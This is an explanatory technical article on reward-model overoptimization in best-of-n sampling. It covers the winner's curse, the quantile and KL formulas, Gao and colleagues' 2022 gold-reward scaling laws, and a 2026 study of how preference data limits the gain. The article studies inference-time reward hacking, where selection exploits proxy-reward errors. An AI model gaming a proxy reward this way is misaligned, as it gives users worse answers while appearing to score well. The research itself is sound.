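# Overoptimization of reward models by best-of-n sampling and search at inference time

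## How best-of-n selection works and why its scores mislead

A language model writes an answer by drawing words at random from a probability distribution, so asking it the same question twice usually produces two different answers, and one is often better. Best-of-n sampling uses this variation by drawing n answers from the model, scoring each one with a separate system, and giving the user the highest-scoring answer. Engineers also call the method rejection sampling or reranking. It needs no further training of the language model, but it takes roughly n times as much computation as a single answer.

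The weak point of best-of-n selection is the score, which is usually another model's estimate of quality and therefore contains errors. Taking the top-scoring answer from a handful of candidates tends to improve quality. When there are thousands of candidates, the search also finds answers that score highly because the scorer overrates them, and the average quality of the returned answer can level off or fall while its average score keeps rising. Researchers call such a fall overoptimization, or inference-time reward hacking when it comes from selection alone. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

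### Reward models, proxy reward and true reward

In most of this work the scorer is a reward model, which learns from human comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out a recipe that much later work has followed. They showed hired labelers two summaries of the same Reddit post, asked which was better, and collected more than 64,000 such judgments. They then took a language model that could already write summaries, gave it a new output layer that produces a single number r, and trained it to give the preferred summary the higher number. For each comparison the training loss is

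loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(other) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance that a labeler prefers the first answer, 1 to 73%, and 2 to 88%. The loss depends only on differences, so adding 100 to every score would not change it, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used the same scale to rate answers to questions. They likened it to Elo ratings in chess and counted a tie as half a win for each side.

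A model trained this way can match human judges fairly well and still have a consistent bias. On news summaries, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). But it favored longer summaries. When labelers had improved a summary with an edit that also shortened it, the model scored the improved version higher in only 62.6% of cases, while human evaluators preferred it in 76.4%. Selection can exploit a bias like this because, among many candidates, some will be long without being better.

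Selection uses a proxy reward to estimate the true reward, which is the quality one cares about. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) formalizes the usual situation, in which nobody observes the true reward and the developer has only a proxy fitted to M pairwise comparisons. Experiments on overoptimization need a better measure of the true reward, so researchers either choose tasks where they can check correctness, such as mathematics and code, or use a larger reward model in place of human judges and call its score the gold reward. In mathematics and code, a verifier such as a set of unit tests can also replace the reward model for scoring samples during selection.

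Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task. Under overoptimization, the proxy reward rises on fresh examples too, but it no longer tracks the goal. Testing on more prompts with the same reward model therefore won't reveal the problem.

### The procedure and its early use

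Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, write best-of-n as a short algorithm. For a given prompt:

1. Draw n answers independently from a fixed language model, the reference model.
2. Compute the proxy reward of each answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest proxy reward.

Stiennon and colleagues used this procedure early on to compare scoring methods. They selected summaries from larger and larger sets of candidates, using either their reward models or ROUGE, an older metric that counts overlapping words, and asked people to judge the winners. With ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level. Nakano and colleagues applied the method to question answering with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering. Labelers preferred the best of 64 answers from its largest version to a single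 answer from the same model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself to raise the same reward, won only 58% of such comparisons. These figures do not isolate the effect of selection because, as Nakano and colleagues point out, 64 attempts can visit many more web pages than one.

### The winner's curse

Khalaf and colleagues use an auction to explain why the winning answer's score is inflated. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest estimate wins. That estimate is usually too high, even if the bidders are unbiased. The invented scores below show the same effect for six answers to one prompt.

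| Answer, in the order drawn | True reward | Scoring error | Proxy reward | Top scorer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 | A |
| B | 6.0 | +0.5 | 6.5 | B |
| C | 4.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | B |
| D | 7.5 | +0.5 | 8.0 | D |
| E | 6.5 | −2.0 | 4.5 | D |
| F | 5.5 | +3.0 | 8.5 | F |

This scorer is right on average, since its errors sum to zero and both rewards have a mean of 5.75. After four draws the top-scoring answer is D, the best in the table. After six it is F, the most overrated, whose true reward is below the average of all six. A high score can come from a good answer or a large positive error, so choosing the maximum favours both.

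Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect in the simplest case. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise with mean zero, and both are normally distributed. Then the expected true reward of an answer with a given score is

average + (score − average) × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

If true reward and noise have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point above average in true reward. A higher score still goes with a higher expected true reward in this model, so more samples would never do harm. But Gao and colleagues, who made the first large measurement of the effect, saw true reward fall and concluded that some other kind of error had to be involved. The winner's curse by itself makes the winning score too high, but true reward falls only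 if the highest-scoring answers are worse than those that score slightly lower.

### The quantile formula

That condition has an exact form, and *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole analysis on it, crediting Khalaf and colleagues with the groundwork. For a given prompt, an answer's score quantile u is the share of the reference model's possible answers whose proxy reward is no higher, so an answer at u = 0.99 is at the boundary of the top 1%. If scores never tie, the quantile of an answer drawn at random from the reference model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

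Best-of-n returns the answer with the highest u among n draws. One draw falls at or below a level t with probability t, and the draws are independent, so all n fall at or below it with probability tⁿ. The derivative of tⁿ is the probability density of the winner's quantile, n·uⁿ⁻¹. Next, let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at quantile u. This is the calibration curve. The losing answers carry no extra information about the winner once its quantile is known, again because the draws are independent. The average true reward of best-of-n, V(n), is therefore the calibration curve averaged with the winner's density as the weight:

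V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

In practice, researchers average Q over many prompts, and the formula also holds for the averaged curve. As a check, if Q(u) = u, so that quality follows rank perfectly, the formula gives V(n) = n/(n+1), which is 0.5 for a single draw and approaches 1 as n grows.

The formula depends only on the order of the scores within each prompt, not on their values. Doubling every score, or applying any other strictly increasing function to them all, leaves the same winner. Gao and colleagues rescaled their reward models after the experiments to make them comparable and noted that this does not affect best-of-n. Recalibrating the scores in this way therefore cannot fix a bad ranking. A user also cannot infer quality from a high winning score unless someone has measured Q at that rank.

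As n grows, the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1. The chance that the winner comes from the top 1% of scores is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| n | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% | Average quantile of the winner | log n − (n−1)/n, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.500 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.909 | 1.40 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.985 | 3.17 |
| 512 | 99% | 0.998 | 5.24 |

(The last column measures selection strength, which comes up below.) At n = 64, nearly half of all returned answers come from the top 1% by score. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, with Q(u) = u, except that the answers in its top 1% are worthless, with Q = 0. This defect lowers the average quality of a random answer only from 0.50 to 0.49. Under best-of-n, however, V(n) climbs to 0.81 at n = 10, drops back to 0.51 at n = 64, and is below 0.01 at n = 512. Gui and colleagues make the same criticism of the usual tests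 of reward models, which average over the whole range of scores, while selection at a large n draws only from the top.

### Continued gain, plateau and decline

The effect of one more sample has a formula of its own, which Gui and colleagues derive:

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

A new sample changes the selection only if it outscores the current best. The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the current best of n samples lies below level u and the new sample lies above it. This probability is largest at u = n/(n+1), which is about 0.985 for the 65th sample. Whether that sample helps depends mostly on whether the calibration curve is rising or falling near that level.

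Gain continues if Q rises all the way to the top of the ranking, with every extra sample improving the average by less and less. If Q flattens out near the top, V(n) approaches a plateau, and more samples waste computation without harming quality. V(n) can decline only if Q turns downward before u = 1. In the usual case, Q and V(n) each have one peak, and the n at which V(n) is highest is the peak budget.

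Past the peak budget, the winner may still be better on average than a single random answer, and many practitioners would accept that. But if the answers at the very top of the ranking are worse than average, a large enough n brings V(n) below V(1), and the user would have done better with a single random answer. In the worst case, Q falls from the start, so the peak budget is 1 and any selection lowers average quality. Khalaf and colleagues list this immediate decline as a separate scenario, along with a rarer one, reward grokking, in which quality first drops and later recovers.

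Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) has no more turns than Q, so if Q has a single peak, V(n) has at most one. Khalaf and colleagues claim that V(n) turns at most once for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. If answers are correct only when their quantile lies between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, V(n) is 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, which makes two turns. Raising n until quality first drops and then stopping is therefore sure to find the best n only if quality does not rise again. Averaging over easy and hard prompts can give Q several turns even when each prompt's Q has only one.

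### How far selection moves the answers

Researchers often plot quality against the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model, and seldom against n itself. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A small value implies that selection has largely preserved the behaviour of the reference model. The usual formula for best-of-n is

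KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

Best-of-n selection changes the density of the score quantile u from uniform on [0, 1] to n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence of the new density from the uniform one is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under the new density. Since the winner's log u averages −1/n, this equals log n − (n−1)/n.

This derivation does not depend on the quality of the scorer. A scorer that ranked answers alphabetically would give the same KL divergence as a perfect judge, so the KL divergence measures only how strongly one selects, not whether the selected answers are better. It also grows slowly with n. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* estimates that best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats.

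The formula is exact when each individual answer has probability zero, so that the same answer never comes up twice. Real language models do not quite satisfy this, but for years papers used the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the good one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64 and grows without limit.

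They also show that the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. At n = 64 and δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.01 nats. The formula is usually accurate at moderate n for answers of a paragraph or more, but it can be badly wrong for a one-word answer or a multiple-choice letter.

### Estimating the whole curve from one pool

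Measuring V(n) directly is wasteful. A single trial of best-of-n at every n from 1 to 64 uses 2,080 draws per prompt, and one trial gives a very noisy estimate. Nakano and colleagues describe a better method, which later experiments have adopted. Draw one pool of K answers per prompt, find the proxy and true reward of each, and sort them by proxy reward from rank 1 (lowest) to rank K. Then consider every possible group of n answers from the pool. The answer at rank j wins a group exactly when the other n−1 members all come from the j−1 answers below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, that happens in C(j−1, n−1) of the C(K, n) groups, so the estimate is

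V(n) ≈ Σ r(j) × C(j−1, n−1) / C(K, n), summed over ranks j from n to K,

where r(j) is the true reward of the answer at rank j. The estimate is unbiased for every n up to K, and no simulation is needed.

Applied to the six invented answers above, with K = 6, it gives a full curve:

| n | Average proxy reward of the winner | Average true reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.75 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 7.13 | 6.23 |
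| 3 | 7.85 | 6.23 |
| 4 | 8.23 | 6.07 |
| 5 | 8.42 | 5.83 |
| 6 | 8.50 | 5.50 |

The proxy reward rises at every step, but the true reward peaks at two or three samples. Six answers to one prompt prove nothing, and a real study averages over hundreds of prompts.

Such a curve is less reliable at large n. The top-ranked answer has a weight of n/K, so at n = K the estimate depends on only one answer per prompt. The result also depends on the substitute for true reward. Nakano and colleagues did not have human judgments for every answer, so they graded the first reward model's winners with a second model trained on separate data. The second model's predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64. Nakano and colleagues expected it to become too optimistic at some larger n, because selection would eventually favor answers that the second model also overrates.

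The method cannot estimate V(n) beyond n = K, since a pool of 256 answers contains no group of 300. Extending the curve by eye does not help either. Gui and colleagues show that if the true reward lies between 0 and 1, a change to Q confined to the top fraction δ of scores can move V(n) by at most 1 − (1−δ)ⁿ. If a reward model misjudges only the top one answer in 100,000, this can shift the average by no more than 0.003 at n = 256, which hardly any experiment could detect, but by as much as 0.63 at n = 100,000. A curve that is still rising at the end of a 256-answer pool could therefore keep rising, level off, or fall steeply at larger n.

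## OpenAI's 2022 measurement of gold reward up to 60,000 samples

In 2022 Gao and colleagues directly measured the gold reward of the selected answer at much larger n, up to 60,000, and found a short formula for how it rises and then falls. Later experiments have used both their setup and their formula.

### A reward model in place of human judges

Such a measurement is expensive because neighbouring points on the curve differ very little, and people would have to compare a great many answers to tell them apart. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and a model with more of them can usually learn more.) OpenAI had trained it for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows written instructions. Its score serves as the gold reward, and the experiment runs as follows:

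1. The reference model, which has 1.2 billion parameters in the main experiments, writes two answers to an instruction. The answer with the higher gold score counts as the preferred one.
2. The researchers collect 100,000 such comparisons, set 10% aside for testing, and train a proxy reward model on the rest. The proxies have between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. The reference model writes a large pool of answers to each prompt. The proxy picks the winner for every n, and the gold model scores it.

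In this setup the gold score is the truth by definition, so any fall in gold reward comes from the proxy's failure to reproduce it. The labels contain no noise, because the answer with the higher gold score always wins the comparison. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, but the results were noisier. They shifted the scores so that the reference model's average answer has a reward of 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gain of 1 is one standard deviation of gold reward.

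### The fitted law and its test

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Another reason to use d for best-of-n is that, if scores follow a normal distribution, the gain with a perfect scorer would be almost exactly proportional to it. The best of n draws then lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean at n = 10, 2.51 at n = 100, 3.24 at n = 1,000 and 3.85 at n = 10,000. Dividing these by d gives 1.30, 1.32, 1.33 and 1.34.

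The curves they measured with imperfect scorers bend downward. The formula that fitted them is

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the average gold reward of the winner, α is the slope at the start, and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. Both are positive constants that the researchers fit separately for each proxy.

In the calibration curve, the term −βd² lowers the true reward by about 2.3β each time the top fraction of the ranking becomes ten times narrower, for example from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. The term αd raises the true reward at each such step, but by less every time, so the loss eventually outweighs the gain.

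The proxy's own score rises faster than αd, which Gao and colleagues attribute to ordinary noise, as in the winner's curse. They attribute β mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a preference for longer answers does harm once selection goes beyond the lengths at which that preference was justified. Gao posted a summary on a discussion forum under the name leogao, and a reader there doubted that the effects separate so neatly. Gao replied that some of the noise does separate cleanly, but agreed that "the rest is a bit blurry".

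Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the extrapolated curve matched the new data well. This prediction is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit alone. However, the maximum value of d, the variable in the formula, increased by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16, although the number of samples grew sixtyfold.

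*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives no comparable formula for the proxy reward. The proxy reward rises roughly linearly with d, with a slight bend, and the paper's fits underestimated it when extended to larger KL divergences. The formula for gold reward therefore cannot convert an observed proxy reward into a gold reward.

### Where the peak lies

The peak follows from the formula by elementary calculus. The slope of R(d) = αd − βd² is α − 2βd, which is zero at

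d = α/(2β).

Putting this value back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

R = α²/(2β) − α²/(4β) = α²/(4β).

At the peak, the loss term cancels exactly half of what αd alone would give. (The caption to the paper's plot of predicted maximum scores gives α/(2β), which is the peak's position, not its height.) The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's d and therefore four times its KL divergence. Beyond that point, a single random answer would be better on average.

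The paper shows the fitted coefficients only in plots, so the following numbers are invented. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, gold reward peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a gain of one standard deviation. Best-of-n reaches this peak at about 147 samples, where log n − (n−1)/n = 4. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which best-of-n would reach at about 24 million samples.

| n | KL divergence, in nats | d | Gold reward R(d) |
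|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

In this example, the first ten samples bring 83% of the best possible gain, and the next 137 bring the rest. The curve is so flat around its peak that an experiment ending at n = 1,000 would show a decline of only 0.05, which noise could easily hide. At 60,000 samples the decline is clear, and a developer would have generated 400 times as many answers as at the peak and gotten worse results.

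The height of the peak is also much easier to predict than the peak budget. If β is 0.20 instead of 0.25, the height rises from 1 to 1.25, but the peak moves to 6.25 nats and the peak budget rises from 147 samples to about 1,400, because n grows exponentially with KL divergence. Missing the peak budget by a factor of a few reduces quality only slightly, but it can waste a lot of computation.

### Reward-model size, training data and reference-model size

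With the reference model and the 90,000 training comparisons held fixed, Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies gave better results. Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of proxy parameters. β fell as the proxy grew, which raises the peak gold reward and moves it to a larger KL divergence. The researchers could therefore predict the best attainable gold reward for a given proxy size.

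More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance, and selecting with them brought almost no gain in gold reward. Gao and colleagues tested whether these proxies needed more training steps and found that they needed new examples instead. A reward model that guesses has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 on average, and four passes over the same comparisons brought it only to 0.684, with no change in gold reward. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655 and gave substantially better gold reward.

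Larger proxies did not need much less data to pass the threshold. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so the threshold may be peculiar to this setup. α and β also varied less cleanly with the amount of data than with proxy size, and the paper offers no explicit law for how they depend on data.

They also suspected that two reward models with equal loss on the held-out comparisons would be equally robust to selection, whatever their size and training data. A developer could then judge a reward model's safety from its held-out loss, which is easy to measure. They found only weak evidence for this, mostly from averages over several training runs, and a later experiment gave evidence against it for individual models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the 2022 experiment with openly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five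 reward models of 44 million parameters on identical data, varying only the random seed. The one with the highest held-out loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. The smooth law therefore describes an average over reward models, and an individual model may do better or worse than that average.

Gao and colleagues also replaced the reference model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, while selecting with the same proxy of 12 million. The larger model's answers were better from the start and gained less from selection. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same, though one might expect a stronger model to exploit the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The results were similar with a proxy of 3 billion parameters. If this held generally, a developer could replace the reference model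 without measuring the peak budget again, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two sizes are too few to establish it.

### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also optimized the same proxies by reinforcement learning. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for training on human feedback, and fitted its gold reward with a different formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

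This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. For best-of-n the KL ratio is 4, so gold reward declines more gradually under reinforcement learning. The same α fit all proxy sizes, and only β changed.

The formula cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which removes the problem but extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried subtracting a power of d instead of the logarithm. This version needs an extra constant, and its best fits used very small powers, which come close to a logarithm.

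Reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve gold reward and to damage it, because KL divergence grows differently in the two methods. Best-of-n only chooses among answers that the reference model wrote, and its KL divergence grows roughly as log n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model that the previous step produced, and the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

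In theory, best-of-n also seems to gain a lot of proxy reward for a given KL divergence. The highest average proxy reward at any KL divergence comes from multiplying each answer's probability by an exponential function of its reward, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to one. Beirami and colleagues cite later work showing that best-of-n comes close to this optimum in the limit. They also cite several experiments in which it did better than reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence.

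Reinforcement learning's peak comes at a higher KL divergence, but that does not make it the safer method. In an earlier post on the same research, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning could typically go to about 10 nats, on tasks such as summarization, before true reward began to fall. It warned that "not all nats are equal". A model could move a long way from the reference model by changing how it phrases greetings, with no effect on reward, while a very small change aimed at a weakness in the proxy could do great harm. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods, although it gives clean curves within one method.

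They therefore also plotted gold reward against proxy reward. By this measure the two methods look much more alike. Reinforcement learning needs a larger rise in proxy reward at first to achieve the same gold reward, but its gold reward then peaks higher than that of best-of-n. The n that best-of-n needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence, so reinforcement learning takes less compute to apply strong optimization.

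Developers often add a penalty during reinforcement learning that grows with the KL divergence, to try to keep the model away from the region where the proxy fails. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so its effect on gold reward was the same as stopping training earlier. The researchers saw signs that this result depends on the training settings, and leogao wrote on the forum that they were less confident in it than in their other findings. Best-of-n has no counterpart to the penalty, since choosing n fixes the KL divergence.

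### Limits of the gold-reward setup

The gold model is also a reward model and makes errors. The paper shows the answers that best-of-n selected with the 12-million-parameter proxy for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Selected answer, in brief | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
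| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer, a sponge, is selected at n = 10, but a wrong answer has replaced it by n = 30. The gold reward dips, then reaches a new high at n = 30,000, because the gold model scores the pothole, also a wrong answer, above the sponge. Gao and colleagues note that single prompts are much more erratic than the averages, so this case proves nothing about the overall curve. It does show that a gold score can rise while the answer gets worse.

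The gold model's errors probably make the measured curves too favourable. The proxies learn from its labels and share its GPT-3 architecture, so they may pick up some of its mistaken preferences. Human approval could then start to fall while gold reward is still rising. Gao and colleagues list this possible correlation between reward models, which they did not test, as a limitation. The setup also omits any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Gao thinks such a mismatch plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying goals for AI systems.

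The noiseless labels also differ from practice, since human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time. Coste and colleagues' replication used a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a reference model of 1.4 billion and up to 12,500 samples per prompt, or about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100 GPU. They reproduced the trends in reward-model size and data, but only after flipping 25% of the labels at random. With clean labels, they found overoptimization by best-of-n hard to observe within their range.

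Other evidence suggests that label noise matters. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator that replaces human annotators with large language models. Their simplest version, a single GPT-4 prompt, agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another (65% against 66%), but it gave qualitatively different results from human feedback, especially on overoptimization. They then used 13 different simulated annotators and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate the variability of human judgment. This version reproduced the overoptimization seen with human feedback.

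If label noise makes gold reward peak at fewer samples, the peak for a reward model trained on human comparisons may come at a smaller budget than the 2022 curves suggest. However, the 2022 experiment showed a clear decline with clean labels, so noise is not necessary for a decline. That experiment covered a larger range than the other one (10 nats against 8.4), but the two also used different models, prompts and gold scores, and nobody has isolated the cause of the discrepancy. The peak budget of one setup is a poor guide to that of another. Gao and colleagues report visually similar curves for the WebGPT task, which supports the general shape.

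The horizontal axis is also somewhat uncertain, because the KL divergences were calculated with the usual formula for best-of-n rather than measured. At n = 60,000, the bound from Beirami and colleagues guarantees an error below 0.01 nats only if no answer has a probability above about one in 700 billion. Short answers such as "A sponge" are far more likely than that, so for some prompts the true KL divergence must have been lower than the plotted one. This doesn't affect the number of samples at which gold reward peaks, because the formula only converts n to a KL divergence.

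Gao and colleagues found the law by trying formulas on their curves instead of deriving it, though leogao suspects that a deeper theoretical reason exists. Theory can account for part of the law. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that, if true rewards are normally distributed, no selection method can gain more than √2 · d standard deviations. This bound fits the initial rise in proportion to d and would limit α to about 1.41. It does not predict a decline, so the term −βd² remains an empirical finding.

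The law must also fail at some larger n, because it predicts that gold reward falls without limit. A model with a maximum answer length can write only finitely many answers. As n grows, best-of-n returns the answer with the highest proxy reward more and more often, and the average gold reward approaches that answer's gold reward.

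## The 2026 experiment on preference data and the height of the peak

Gao and colleagues found that more training comparisons raise the gold reward of the selected answers, but they had no formula for the effect. In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. According to them, the largest achievable gain in true reward over a random answer grows in proportion to

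√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence from the reference model that selection may use. While K is smaller than log M, stronger selection can still bring gains. Beyond that point only more comparisons raise the limit, and they raise it slowly.

### The experiment

As in the 2022 experiment, a "gold" reward model takes the place of human judges. It has 70 billion parameters. The proxy models come from the openly available Qwen3 family and have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The prompts are English questions that people asked chatbots on LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots.

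1. The reference model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, writes 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. The researchers sort the answers to each prompt into 300 pairs, so that each answer appears in only one comparison, and the gold model picks the better of each pair. This gives 300,000 comparisons.
3. They train proxies on subsets of between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.
4. The reference model writes 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, about a third of which concern coding. For a range of n up to 8,192, or 8.0 nats, the researchers calculate the average gold reward of the best-of-n winner with the pool estimator from WebGPT.
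5. For each proxy they record the highest point of this curve, measured in standard deviations of gold reward above a random answer.

The recorded peak is the result a developer would get by knowing the best n. The researchers find that n by using the gold model on the test prompts, so a real developer should expect a somewhat lower result.

The larger training sets in the experiment have more prompts, always with 300 comparisons each. The smallest set has two prompts and the largest has 1,000. Each update uses 600 comparisons, so the proxy gets one training update on the smallest set and 500 on the largest. Gao and colleagues had found that repeated passes over the same comparisons did not help, so the number of updates is probably not what matters. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts, and 300,000 comparisons on a handful of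 prompts might help much less.

### The two limits on the gain

The proof replaces the language model with a fixed list of answers. The true reward of each answer is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is available at selection time with probability p, regardless of its quality. Someone who has seen the M comparisons must then pick one of the available answers. The gain Δ is the expected reward of the chosen answer minus μ.

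The limit from the KL budget takes three steps:

1. The reference model chooses without regard to reward, so the reward R of its answer follows the normal distribution. For any positive number t, the average of exp(t(R − μ)) is then at most exp(t²σ²/2).
2. A general inequality limits how far the average of any quantity f can rise when one distribution replaces another. The new average is at most the KL divergence between the two plus the logarithm of the old average of exp(f). With f = t(R − μ) and a KL divergence of at most K, this gives tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2.
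3. Dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. This holds for every t, and the best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

The limit from the data ends in the same algebra:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Since rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about any other answer, and its expected reward remains μ.
2. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of Z, the amount by which the best available answer among those 2M exceeds μ. (Z counts as zero if none does.)
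3. exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over the available compared answers. On average at most 2pM of them are available, so the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2).
4. By Jensen's inequality, t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of the average of exp(tZ). Hence Δ ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2, which is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. The best t gives Δ ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

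The limit from the data would hold even if we knew the exact reward of every compared answer. It therefore also holds for noisy labels, but it may be far above what is achievable from comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a method can come within a constant factor of these limits. It compares every pair among about √(2M) answers to get their complete order, then picks the best of a random subset whose size depends on K. With 300,000 comparisons and every answer available, this ranks 774 answers, and the best of them is about 3.2σ above average, compared with the upper limit of 5.2σ.

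The normal distribution is a simplification. For four test prompts, the researchers plotted the gold rewards of all 8,192 answers, and each distribution had a longer tail on the low side. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the KL limit that doesn't assume a normal distribution. If the true reward always lies between 0 and some maximum, the gain is at most that maximum times √(K/2). For right-or-wrong answers, this limit is uninformative once K reaches 2, at about 19 samples, because it then allows a gain of 100 percentage points.

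### What more data buys

| Comparisons M | log M | √(log M) | Relative to M = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6.40 | 2.53 | 1.00 |
| 4,800 | 8.48 | 2.91 | 1.15 |
| 38,400 | 10.56 | 3.25 | 1.28 |
| 300,000 | 12.61 | 3.55 | 1.40 |

If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), then 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. Doubling the gain would require M⁴ comparisons, which is about 8 × 10²¹ for M = 300,000.

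The researchers fitted curves of the form a + b√(log M). The free constant a is not in the theory, and it allows the measured gain to rise by more or less than 40%. The table gives R², the share of the variation between proxies that the fitted curve accounts for. Each fit covers ten training-set sizes.

| Proxy parameters | Labels | R² under best-of-n | R² under exponential tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
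| 0.6 billion | clean | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | clean | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | clean | 0.972 | 0.970 |

Exponential tilting reweights answers by an exponential function of their reward. The researchers apply it to all 8,192 answers in a pool, using the proxy reward. Soft best-of-n, which Aminian and colleagues analyze, applies the same weights to only n candidates. Exponential tilting gives nearly the same results as best-of-n, so the slow growth with M is not specific to returning the maximum.

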